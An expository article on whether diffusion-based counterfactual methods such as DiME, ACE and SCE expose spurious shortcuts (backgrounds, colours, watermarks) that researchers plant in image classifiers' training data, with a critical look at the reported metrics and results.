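# Testing whether diffusion counterfactuals reveal shortcuts planted in image classifiers

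## Planted shortcuts, counterfactuals and saliency maps

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture, such as "smiling" or "waterbird". The network learns from thousands of labelled examples, and nobody writes down the rule it learns, so researchers have developed methods for finding out which features a trained classifier relies on. One method is to make a counterfactual, an edited version of an image that stays close to the original but gets a different label from the classifier. If closing the mouth in a photograph changes the label from "smiling" to "not smiling", the classifier probably relies on the mouth. Since 2022, many counterfactual methods have used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to keep the edits realistic.

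Auditors hope to use such edits to catch classifiers that rely on the wrong features. To test whether the edits can do this, experimenters plant a false cue in the training data, such as a watermark, a colour or a background, train a classifier on it, and check whether the counterfactuals expose the cue. They can run the same test on saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels or regions that most influenced a classifier's decision.

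### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a feature that a classifier relies on because it predicts the label in the training data, even though it is not what the task is about. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Hospitals diagnose pneumonia at different rates, and their scans contain metal tokens specific to each hospital, so a network can get many answers right by recognising the hospital. Yang and colleagues built a training set from about 20,000 scans in two collections, chosen so that 90% of the scans from one collection were negative for pneumonia and 90% from the other were positive. An ordinary classifier trained on these scans reached 85.0% accuracy on average, but only 10.3% on the worst of the four combinations of collection and diagnosis.

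Average accuracy does not reveal this. An auditor who already suspects that the classifier uses the hospital as a shortcut can compare accuracy across hospitals, but an auditor with no particular suspicion needs a method that finds possible shortcuts. Suppose the auditor edits a scan until the label changes, and a bright mark in the corner disappears. The classifier may rely on the mark, or the editing method may tend to remove bright marks whatever classifier it works on. If the mark stays, either the classifier ignores it or the method missed it. With an ordinary classifier, nobody can check whether the audit is right, because nobody knows what the classifier uses.

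Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that ground-truth explanations are rarely available. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark for removing unwanted concepts from the internal representations of vision models. They measure the success of a removal only on controlled data, where each image has a synthetic twin without the concept.

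Experimenters plant a cue by correlating a feature with the label, so they know in advance which shortcut to look for. The cue is a shortcut only if the trained classifier uses it, which they must check separately, usually on images where the cue and the label disagree.

### Three ways of planting a cue

The best-known planted background is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assembled from two existing collections. They took photographs of birds with outlines accurate to the pixel, cut out each bird, and pasted it onto a new scene. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of the birds of each class stand in front of the matching scene and 5% in front of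 the other one. In the test set each class is split evenly between land and water. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the resulting counts:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |

Only 56 training images contradict the rule that a forest means a landbird. In a harsher version, which *AIM* (2025) describes as the most extreme challenge, every training bird has the matching background, so a classifier could fit the training labels equally well by recognising the birds or the scenery.

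Classifiers pick up the cue, but how strongly depends on their training. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, until it fitted the training set perfectly. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the skewed training set, and 60.0% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and to 6.7% when training stopped after a single pass through the data, while the averages stayed above 93%. Chakraborty and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% for their own ordinary ResNet-50. Some of the shortfall may come from the scarcity of waterbirds, which make up less than a quarter of the training images, rather than from the scenery. Still, networks trained on Waterbirds can behave very differently, so an experimenter who audits one has to check that particular network.

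In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) made Coloured MNIST by planting a colour in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They turned it into a two-class problem by giving each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label, which the classifier has to predict. To choose the colour, they flipped a copy of the final label with probability 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in a second and 0.9 in the test set, and coloured the digit red if the result was 1 and green if it was 0.

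Because of the label noise, someone who read every digit correctly would agree with the final label only 75% of the time, whereas colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. Using colour therefore helps any procedure that only minimises training error. In the test set, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so a rule based on colour alone would score 10%. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, so it seems to have followed colour on most images, but not all. A network that saw the digits in greyscale scored about 73% on both.

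A simpler variant assigns one colour to each class and leaves the labels unchanged. In the version that Chakraborty and colleagues tabulate, 25,284 of the training images of low digits are green and 254 are red, while 24,231 of the high digits are red and 231 are green, a 99% correlation between colour and class. A network could learn the shapes instead without losing accuracy, but theirs scored 99.3% on average and 39.6% on its worst group, so it relied on colour. Yang and colleagues suggest that such behaviour occurs because networks tend to learn features that predict the label well and take little information to encode, and a colour is much easier to encode than the shapes of ten digits.

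Watermarks are the easiest cue to plant. The experimenter overlays a tag, such as a logo, a line of text or a plain patch, and makes its presence or opacity correlate with the class label. Yang and colleagues, for example, used presence. They trained a network to distinguish blond from other hair in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and pasted a blue square of 10 by 10 pixels onto the photographs of blond people with probability 0.9. When opacity is the cue, every image has the tag, but it is faint in one class and strong in the other. Locating the tag is then not enough to identify the shortcut, which is the tag's opacity.

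The three cues also differ in location. A pasted tag covers a small area, usually away from the object, while a planted background surrounds the object. A digit's colour is in the same strokes as its shape, so outlining a set of pixels cannot separate the cue from the causal feature, the feature that defines the class.

### Making a diffusion counterfactual

Bender and colleagues write the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. Take an image x to which the classifier f gives a positive score. The task is to find the image x′ that

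minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ ∈ M,

where d is a measure of distance and M is the set of realistic images. Without the condition on M the search would tend to end in an adversarial example, an image with faint noise added that flips the label and that people cannot see. The diffusion model's job is to keep the search inside M.

A diffusion model rests on a simple way of spoiling a picture. After t steps of added noise, an image x becomes

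zₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε,

where ε is random Gaussian noise and αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. A neural network learns to undo this one step at a time. If it starts from pure noise, it generates a new picture. If it starts from a photograph with a moderate amount of noise, it returns a picture with much the same layout and somewhat different details, and this leaves room for an edit.

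Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced the first counterfactual method of this kind, DiME. It works as follows.

1. Add noise to the photograph up to an intermediate level, by default 60 steps out of 200.
2. Run the denoiser to the end to estimate what the noisy image would look like clean. The classifier learned from clean images, so its output on a noisy one would mean little.
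3. Compute a loss on the clean estimate. One term falls as the classifier's output approaches the target label, and another rises as the estimate moves away from the original photograph. A small extra penalty discourages differences between individual pixels.
4. Take one denoising step, but shift it in the direction that lowers the loss. The denoiser proposes a mean μ and a covariance Σ for the next image, and DiME draws that image from a normal distribution with mean μ − Σ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss.
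5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left. If the label has not changed, increase the weight of the classification term and start again. After three such weights the attempt counts as a failure.

Step 2 makes the method slow because the repeated clean-ups take roughly 1,800 runs of the denoiser per attempt. FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), replaces the expensive gradient with a cheaper estimate and adds a mask that confines the edit to a small region, on the reasoning that shortcuts tend to be localised. ACE, from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), was proposed a year after DiME. It runs an adversarial attack on the image but passes every candidate through a few steps of noising and denoising before the classifier scores it. Afterwards, it restores the original pixels outside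 the edited area. DVCE, from *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), steers the denoising with the gradient of the audited classifier, corrected by the gradient of a second classifier trained against adversarial attacks.

DVCE's second classifier is a problem for an audit because the edits can't be attributed to the audited classifier alone. DVCE's correction applies when the two classifiers' gradients point in sufficiently different directions. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports an angle above 60° for 97.73% of the gradient pairs across 100 images, so the correction was almost always active.

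The other methods have milder versions of the same problem. Jeanneret and colleagues observed that denoising can alter a hairstyle when the target is a smile, which is why ACE ends by restoring pixels. Bender and colleagues add that even a realistic edit may flip the label by exploiting a local irregularity in the classifier that is not typical of its behavior on other images. The distance term probably also makes small cues easier for these methods to find than large ones, because it penalizes removing a small tag much less than turning a lake into a forest.

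### Saliency maps and the expected difference

A saliency map shows how much each part of an image influenced a classifier's output, without changing the image itself. Grad-CAM, a widely used technique, weights each activation map in a network by the gradient of the class score, sums the weighted maps, and overlays the result on the image as a heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Chakraborty and colleagues use, passes the network's output score back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, until every pixel has a relevance score.

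A saliency map can be enough to reveal a pasted patch. Yang and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to networks trained with their blue square, after narrowing one hidden layer to 4, 32 or 128 units. The heat was most concentrated on the square when the layer was narrowest, and also spread to other parts of the photograph as the layer widened. Someone shown the most concentrated heatmaps would have a fair chance of suspecting the square.

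A saliency map with one number per pixel shows how much each pixel influences the prediction, but not which property of the image is responsible. If a tag's opacity predicts the label, the map can highlight the tag without showing that opacity matters. On a coloured digit, it highlights the strokes whether the network uses their colour or their shape. A map that highlights the scenery behind a bird is more informative, because the network shouldn't rely on the background at all, but it doesn't show whether the network responds to water, a blue tint or the absence of trees.

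A counterfactual could in principle settle such cases. If the label flips when a green 3 turns red, the change in colour was enough to flip it, and the same goes for opacity if the label flips when the tag fades. Bender and colleagues say that counterfactuals can include changes in colour or image quality that feature attribution methods, such as saliency maps, may not reveal. A saliency map is therefore expected to show where the influence is, while a counterfactual can also show which property at that location matters.

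This hypothesis depends on two conditions that experimenters have to test. The edit must change the property that the classifier uses and leave the others mostly unchanged, and a person comparing the two pictures must notice the change and interpret it correctly. A counterfactual that turns a green 3 into a red 8 also flips the label, but the viewer learns no more about colour and shape from it than from the heatmap.

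## How a planted-shortcut test is built and scored

A planted-shortcut test has five steps:

1. Plant a cue in the training data and train a classifier on it.
2. Confirm that the classifier uses the cue.
3. Generate counterfactuals for a set of test images.
4. Measure which features the edits changed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on a control classifier, which learned the same task from data without the planted correlation.

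Recovery means that the classifier uses the cue and the cue visibly changes in the counterfactuals. Applying the same editing method to a control classifier shows how often the method changes the cue when the classifier does not use it.

### Planting the cue

In the simplest design, the cue is the only feature that predicts the label. FakeMNIST, for instance, gives handwritten digits random labels and encodes each label in a row of ten pixels in the top left corner. A network that does better than chance must be using those pixels. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, used the dataset to check whether counterfactual methods change the row and leave the digit alone.

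Most experimenters plant the shortcut alongside a correct feature that the classifier could have used instead, because an auditor wants to know whether the edits pick out the shortcut in that situation. Bender and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called Square, in which each image shows a small square on a plain background. The images vary only in the square's intensity, the background's intensity, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The correct label depends on whether the square's intensity exceeds 0.5, but in the training data the background's intensity correlates with the square's. The background covers more pixels and never moves, and the network learns to rely on it.

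Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, planted subtler cues for a user study. Their image generator, Two4Two, draws two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each with four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs stays extended while the other slides along the spine, and the sliding pair's position, a number from 0 to 1, is the causal feature. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally common, so leg position can't distinguish them there, and a network can classify more accurately by using any other feature that does.

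One planted cue is the animal's colour, which runs from red to blue. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour adds information where the legs give none. Outside that range, this difference gradually disappears. The other cue is the shape of the blocks, which runs from cubes to spheres. Animals with a leg position below 0.45 have mostly cubic blocks and those above 0.55 have mostly round ones, but in between every shape is equally likely. Shape therefore correlates with the label but adds nothing to what the legs already show. Background colour, posture and position are independent of the class.

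### Confirming that the classifier uses the cue

Sixt and colleagues point out that whether a network uses a planted cue depends on its architecture, its training and even its random initial weights. Two4Two generates every image from a list of parameters, so they could change one parameter, keep the others fixed, and compare the network's output on the two images. They recorded how often the predicted class flipped and the median size of the change in the logit, the raw score that determines the class. They also fitted a straight line that predicts the change in the logit from the change in the parameter. R² is the share of the variation in the logit change that this line explains.

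| Feature changed | Role in the dataset | Predictions flipped | Median logit change | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | Causal feature | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Colour | Planted cue | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | Planted cue | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | Unbiased | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Sideways rotation | Unbiased | 3.48% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Background colour | Unbiased | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

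Only R² separates shape from the unbiased features. An experimenter who looked only at flips might conclude that the network uses the background about two-thirds as much as shape. The median logit change is even more misleading, because it ranks shape below bending and rotation. Changing the background sometimes flips a close decision, but it raises the logit about as often as it lowers it, while changing the colour moves the logit fairly consistently in one direction.

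So the network clearly uses colour, and it uses shape only a little. Missing colour is therefore a serious failure in an audit, much worse than missing shape. A flip rate of 3.92% can be judged high or low only by comparison with the unbiased features. R² can also miss a network's dependence on colour, because the fit is linear. If a network responded in the same way to both extremes of colour, its R² could be close to zero.

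Photographs do not come with a list of parameters, but the birds in Waterbirds have outlines, so experimenters can lift a bird off its scene and put it on another. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, do this to study how a cue's influence spreads through the layers of a network. If F is the bird, A the mask that outlines it and B the original scene, the original image x and its matched partner x′ are

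x = A · F + (1 − A) · B and x′ = A · F + (1 − A) · B′,

where B′ is a scene of the opposite type, which they draw without regard to the bird's class. The bird keeps its pixels, size and position. The influence of the background on that image is

Δ = z(x) − z(x′),

where z is the logit of the class that the network predicted for the original. Wang and Lu keep a pair for their analysis if Δ is at least 0.5, whether or not the label flips.

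The researchers check the image pairs before examining the classifier. Pixels outside the background may change by no more than 1/255 of the intensity range on average, and a separate vision network must give the birds in each pair nearly the same representation. The researchers also inspect 100 random pairs for each dataset and editing procedure, and revise the settings if more than 5% have visible faults.

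This measurement needs no generative model, so a generator's mistakes cannot distort it. It also isolates a classifier's reliance on the shortcut better than accuracy does, because a swap compares each bird with itself. Wang and Lu's ordinarily trained networks scored 96.8% on average and 75.8% on the worst group, averaged over two architectures, but some of that gap may come from the scarcity of waterbirds in training. The method also works for pasted objects if the experimenter has kept the original image.

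A fixed threshold has the same problem as the flip counts in Two4Two, because any new scene will move the logit somewhat. Swapping one lake for another would show how much. To judge a whole classifier, an experimenter should also average Δ over all images, including those where it is negative, rather than over only the pairs that pass. The swap can check an audit but not replace it, because it works only for a cue that someone already knows about and can cut out.

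### Measuring what the edits changed

With a pasted tag, the experimenter knows which pixels to compare. Other cues usually require an oracle, which is a model or annotation that supplies the ground truth. For faces, Bender and colleagues use a network that recognises 40 attributes, such as smiling and blond hair. They also plant a cue in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, by selecting malignant samples from one hospital and benign samples from another. They trained the oracle for this test to predict both tissue type and hospital on the full collection, where the two are not correlated. An oracle trained on the biased selection might also use the shortcut, and would then register a change of tissue when only the hospital's staining had changed.

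Sixt and colleagues trained an observer network on an unbiased version of Two4Two to predict an image's parameters, which it did almost exactly. They applied it to counterfactuals from an invertible neural network, which needs no separate generator because it can turn its internal features back into an image. Over each series of edits, the average change was 0.662 in leg position, 0.624 in shape, 0.440 in colour and 0.045 in background. Shape changed more than colour although the invertible network depends less on shape, perhaps because leg position and shape are correlated in the training images. The size of a change in a counterfactual therefore does not reliably show how much the classifier uses that feature.

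Hvilshøj and colleagues propose the Label Variation Score, which uses a separate oracle for each kind of label:

LVS = average of JS(o(x), o(x′)),

where o(x) and o(x′) are the oracle's probabilities for the original and the counterfactual, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. On FakeMNIST, a method based on an invertible network scored high for the coloured pixels and zero for the digits, as it should. Two methods based on gradient descent scored lower for the pixels and also altered the digits.

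A simpler oracle score is the share of counterfactuals that the audited classifier and an independent classifier, the oracle, put in the same class. In a planted-shortcut test, this score can fall when an edit exposes the shortcut. Suppose an edit removes a tag, leaves the smile intact and flips the audited classifier's label to "not smiling". This is a false counterfactual, because the label changes while the causal feature stays the same. An oracle that recognises smiles correctly will still label the image "smiling", so the two labels differ and the score drops.

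### Four outcomes and the control classifier

After these measurements there are four possible outcomes:

| | Edits change the cue | Edits leave the cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the cue | Recovery | Miss |
| Classifier does not use the cue | False alarm | Correct negative |

The test can miss a shortcut because the diffusion model cannot draw the cue. Suppose the model was trained on faces without tags, and the classifier uses a tag as evidence of smiling. To flip the classifier's prediction for a serious face through the shortcut, the model would have to add a tag, which was absent from its training data, so it will probably widen the mouth instead. The same model could also cause false alarms, because it may remove tags along with the noise whichever classifier is guiding it.

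Adversarial noise also causes misses. The label flips, but the tag and the face look the same as before, so a viewer learns nothing from the pair. A diffusion model reduces this problem but does not remove it.

False alarms can also arise when the diffusion model has learned the planted correlation. This can happen when it is trained on the same biased faces as the classifier, where tags appear mainly on people who smile. If a classifier that uses only the mouth guides the diffusion model towards a serious face, the model may remove the tag as well as close the mouth. When the classifier does use the tag, this tendency inflates recovery, because the diffusion model would have removed some tags even if the classifier did not use them.

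The experimenter uses a control classifier to measure how often this happens. It should have the same architecture as the audited classifier, and the cue should be equally common in both classes of its training images, so that the cue is familiar but doesn't help predict the class. The experimenter confirms that the control ignores the cue, then runs the same generator on the same test images with the same settings. If the counterfactuals fail to reveal a planted shortcut, the control cannot explain why. To check whether the generator can reproduce a tag at all, the experimenter could add noise to some tagged images and denoise them without any classifier.

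### Flip rate, non-adversarial rate, dominant rate and sparsity

Bender and colleagues begin with the flip rate,

FR = F / N,

where N is the number of images for which a method attempted a counterfactual and F is the number whose label it changed. They calculate the remaining scores from the successful flips only. The non-adversarial rate is

NA = F₂ / F,

where F₂ is the number of flips that also flip a second network. They make this network by distillation, which means training it to reproduce the audited classifier's outputs, and start it from different random weights. Noise that exploits the particular weights of one network will usually fail on the other.

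The dominant rate applies to two competing features, one of which the experimenter designates as dominant. On Square this is the background. The formula is

DR = R′ / R,

where R′ is the share of counterfactuals in which the designated feature changes, and R is the share of images on which it truly outweighs its competitor. An experimenter could estimate R from images where the two features point to different labels. Finally, if Δ lists the changes in all the features that an oracle measures,

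sparsity = 1 − avg|Δ| / max|Δ|,

where the average leaves out the largest change. Sparsity is 1 if a single feature changed and 0 if all of them changed equally.

In an example with invented numbers, an experimenter attempts counterfactuals for 200 faces with tags, and 160 of them flip, so the flip rate is 80%. The second network flips on 136 of those 160, so the non-adversarial rate is 85%. The tag is the designated feature, and earlier tests showed that it outweighs the mouth on 80% of the images. The edits change the tag in 96 of the 160 flips, or 60%, so the dominant rate is 0.60 / 0.80 = 75%. In one counterfactual, the oracle's reading changes by 0.8 for the tag, 0.2 for the mouth, 0.1 for the hair and 0 for the lighting. The last three average 0.1, so sparsity is 1 − 0.1 / 0.8 = 87.5%.

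Sparsity would have been the same if the mouth had changed by 0.8 and the tag by 0.2, so it doesn't measure which feature changed. The dominant rate leaves out the 40 failed attempts, and with those included, the tag changed in only 48% of cases. If the edits also changed the tag in 45% of a control classifier's flips, the audited classifier's rate would be only 15 percentage points higher than the control's.

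If the edits had instead changed the tag in 144 of the 160 flips, R′ would be 90% and the dominant rate 112.5%. The rate exceeds 100% whenever the edits change the designated feature more often than it dominates the decision, which is a sign of overshooting, not of a better explanation. Bender and colleagues report 103.9% for their own method on Square. R′ cannot exceed 100%, so the background must have dominated on at most about 96% of the images. Even a rate of exactly 100% does not mean that the edits changed the right feature on each image, because the formula only compares two overall shares.

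Bender and colleagues also audited smile and hair-colour classifiers on faces without a planted tag. They don't report a dominant rate for these classifiers, so these runs can't be used to estimate how often the methods raise false alarms. They also don't report gain, which measures how much retraining with the counterfactuals repairs a classifier, because they compute it only when the training data contains a planted correlation.

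### Why realism and closeness do not measure recovery

Many papers rate counterfactuals by their distance from the original and by how realistic they look. A common measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a network's internal statistics for the edited images with those for real ones. Lower is better for both scores. Hvilshøj and colleagues tested such scores on counterfactuals for ordinary MNIST digits. A method that adjusts pixels by gradient descent had an average distance of 16.07 and an FID of 50.23, against 99.17 and 90.73 for a method based on an invertible network. The pixel method scored better on both, but its digits looked less realistic, and an independent classifier assigned the new label to 73.38% of them, against 93.13% for the invertible-network method.

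On faces, the more realistic images correctly got better FID scores, but the pixel method still scored better on distance. The comparison is not quite fair to either method, because the invertible network was also its own classifier and the pixel method explained a different one. Still, it shows that small, nearly invisible edits can score well.

The scores would be a poor measure of recovery even without this flaw, because neither measures whether the edit changed the planted cue. A sharp photograph in which the mouth closes and the tag stays can score as well as one in which the tag disappears. With a planted background, a good distance score may even be evidence against recovery, since changing the background means repainting most of the picture. Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-quality image that correctly shows which features the classifier uses is worth more than a polished one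 that does not.

### Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Bender and colleagues designed Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) to avoid adversarial edits, keep changes few, and find more than one way of flipping a label. It works as follows:

1. Distil the audited classifier into a surrogate with smoother gradients.
2. Add noise to the image, denoise it with a diffusion model, and compute how the surrogate's score on the result depends on the image. Move the image a small step in the direction that lowers the score.
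3. Block any part of the change that repeats an earlier counterfactual for the same image.
4. Reset regions that do not need to change to their original pixels.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the audited classifier's own score falls below a threshold.

The surrogate is meant to help where the classifier's score is flat, which gives the search no direction, or has small dips where the search gets stuck. During distillation it is trained to match the classifier on blends of two images and on images with adversarial noise, and its activation functions are smooth, so its gradient follows the broad trend of the classifier's score. DVCE also uses a second network, but SCE's surrogate imitates the audited classifier, and the audited classifier's output determines when the search stops. The search could still miss a cue that the surrogate failed to copy. The non-adversarial rate may also favour SCE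 somewhat, because the network that checks the flips is another distilled copy of the same classifier.

A penalty on the total pixel change and step 4 keep the edits sparse. ACE restores pixels only once, at the end, while SCE restores them after every step, so SCE never moves far from the original in regions it will later restore.

Forced diversity matters most when a classifier uses both a shortcut and the causal feature. The first counterfactual for a smiling face might close the mouth, and an auditor who saw only that one would find nothing wrong. SCE then locks that change, so the second counterfactual must flip the label another way, perhaps by fading the tag. Bender and colleagues generate one or two counterfactuals per image, then group similar changes across the dataset and rank the groups by the size of the change. They measure diversity as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two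 feature changes, which is 0 when both go in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. A second counterfactual also gives the generator another chance to change a cue by accident, so a control classifier needs the same number of counterfactuals per image.

To see what each part contributes, they removed the parts one at a time and repeated the audit on Square (all values in per cent):

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
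|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| No diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 88.8 | 74.8 |
| No smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 |
| No sparse edits | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 6.5 |
| No forced diversity | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 7.4 |

Removing smoothing had the largest effect, with only 2% of attempts then flipping the label. The perfect sparsity in that row comes from those few successes, so the other scores mean little without the flip rate. Sparse edits helped recover the shortcut as well as making the counterfactuals easier to read. Without them, every label still flipped and nearly all the flips held on the second network, but the dominant rate fell to 25.8%, so most of the counterfactuals no longer changed the background the classifier relied on.

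## Watermarks and other pasted marks

Watermarks are a good cue to plant because classifiers have learned them by accident before. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Bender and colleagues recreated this with faces by pasting a mark resembling a copyright tag into the bottom right corner of CelebA photographs, so that its presence correlated with smiling. The causal feature is the height of the corners of the mouth. The tag is easy to learn because it always looks much the same and stays in the same place, while mouths vary a lot between photographs.

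They audited two classifiers trained on these photographs: ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, and ViT-16B, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. For each, they compared their own method, SCE, with ACE, DiME and FastDiME. Because they had placed the tag themselves, they had segmentation masks marking which pixels belong to the tag's location and which to the foreground. Comparing an original with its counterfactual inside each mask shows where the edit took place. They don't report how strongly tag and smile were correlated, so it is hard to tell how much the training data favoured reliance on the tag.

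### How many flips hold on a second network

The non-adversarial rate covers only the successful flips. Multiplying it by the flip rate gives the share of all attempts that end in a robust flip, meaning one that also flips the second network:

| Classifier | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Robust flips, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
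| ResNet-18 | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% |
| ResNet-18 | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94% |
| ViT-16B | ACE | 59.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| ViT-16B | DiME | 90.0% | 15.6% | 14% |
| ViT-16B | FastDiME | 75.0% | 10.7% | 8% |
| ViT-16B | SCE | 66.5% | 63.9% | 42% |

On ResNet-18, DiME's flip rate is close to SCE's, but about seven in eight of DiME's flips fail on the second network. An auditor using DiME would get a counterfactual for most faces but learn little from it. Bender and colleagues describe ACE's counterfactuals as often hard to distinguish from the originals, and those of DiME and FastDiME as similar. The auditor would often see two seemingly identical photographs with different labels. ACE produced no counterfactual in 66% of attempts because the label did not change.

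The share of robust flips is only a rough guide to how many counterfactuals are informative. An edit that barely crosses the decision boundary may visibly fade the tag but fail on the second network, and a robust flip may involve neither the tag nor the mouth. When Bender and colleagues audited a smile classifier on faces without tags, one of SCE's edits drew a black outline around the face and left the smile unchanged.

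The other three methods can edit smiles. On the same untagged faces, ACE achieved robust flips in 97% of attempts, DiME in 91% and FastDiME in 78%, compared with 75% for SCE. So their poor results on tagged faces probably don't come from careless use. One possible explanation is that the score of a classifier that relies on a tag stays flat until the tag is almost gone. SCE's smoothing is meant for such cases, but Bender and colleagues tested its effect only on Square.

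SCE did much worse on ViT-16B. It failed to flip a third of the faces, and over a third of its flips did not hold on the second network. The flip rates on tagged faces are all multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 attempts per method. If there were 200, SCE flipped about 150 more faces than ACE on ResNet-18 and about 20 more on ViT-16B. The ResNet-18 lead is far too large to be chance, but the ViT-16B lead could easily shrink in another sample.

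The team that developed SCE ran this comparison and chose the measures. Delzer and Bender's later study shares an author with the SCE paper and uses SCE as its only counterfactual method, so it doesn't test the ranking. A rerun of all four methods by researchers who developed none of them would be better evidence.

### Did the edits change the tag?

A robust flip counts as recovery only if the tag visibly changes. The relevant measure seems to be the dominant rate for the designated feature. On ResNet-18 it was 70.0% for ACE, 74.7% for DiME, 86.6% for FastDiME and 81.7% for SCE. On ViT-16B it was 100.0% for both ACE and SCE, 87.5% for DiME and 91.7% for FastDiME.

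These numbers measure recovery only if the designated feature is the tag, and Bender and colleagues don't say whether it is. When they define the measure, their example of a dominant feature is one that covers many pixels. A face covers more pixels than a tag, which suggests that the designated feature is the face. A high rate would then mean that the edits often changed the face. But in their supplement they call the tag "a very available feature", and they also describe the designated feature in Square, the background, as the more available one. This suggests that the designated feature here is the tag. The tag could even be the larger feature if its competitor is the mouth and not the whole face.

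The ViT-16B results weakly suggest that the designated feature is the tag. ACE and SCE both scored exactly 100.0%, and the simplest explanation is that the designated feature dominated on every image and changed in every flip. If that feature were the face, the classifier would hardly be relying on the tag, yet retraining with SCE's counterfactuals reduced its errors on data without the planted correlation. This isn't conclusive, because the two shares could also be equal at some lower value. The paper and its supplement don't settle the question, but the code that computed the rate should.

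If the designated feature is the tag, SCE's edits changed it in at most 81.7% of the flips on ResNet-18, or 77% of all attempts, and in fewer if the tag did not dominate on every image. Even this would not reliably measure how often the edits reveal the tag, because faint noise across the whole picture would alter the pixels under the tag's mask without changing anything a person could see. FastDiME also has the highest dominant rate on ResNet-18, although 85% of its flips fail on the second network. There is no control classifier for comparison.

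The sparsity scores are consistent with the noise explanation. On ResNet-18, they are 4.3% for DiME, 7.85% for FastDiME, 29.3% for ACE and 72.5% for SCE. If the score compares the changes in the two masked regions, which seems likely on these data, DiME changed the face and the tag by almost the same amount, while SCE concentrated its edits on one of them. The score doesn't show which one. So the results are good evidence that SCE makes robust, concentrated edits to tagged faces, at least for ResNet-18, but they don't show how often those edits expose the tag.

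### A changed mouth and a changed watermark

Delzer and Bender give an example in which the watermark clearly changes. They put a watermark on every face and varied its opacity from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). In one version of the dataset, 98% of smiling faces have a watermark with an opacity above 0.5, and 98% of serious faces have a fainter one. The training set has 800 photographs, so only eight smiling faces have a faint mark and only eight serious faces have a bold one.

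The ResNet-18 trained on this set scored 94.0% on validation images with the same correlation. On 19,400 test images, where the four combinations of smile and watermark are equally common, it scored 51.3% overall and 7.3% on the worst combination. A classifier that used only the watermark's opacity would score 50% on that test, so this one had evidently learned little else.

The example consists of two counterfactuals made with SCE, both of which turn "not smiling" into "smiling". In one, the person now smiles. In the other, the mouth stays the same and the watermark becomes more opaque, which makes it a false counterfactual. Next to each original and its counterfactual, Delzer and Bender print a map of the differences between them, which helps because a more opaque watermark in a corner is easy to overlook.

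The auditor needed the second edit because the changed mouth alone would not have exposed the shortcut. In the earlier test on tagged faces, SCE's diversity score was 30.9% for ResNet-18 and 22.7% for ViT-16B, while no other method exceeded 1.8%. With the other methods, a second counterfactual for the same face mostly repeats the first.

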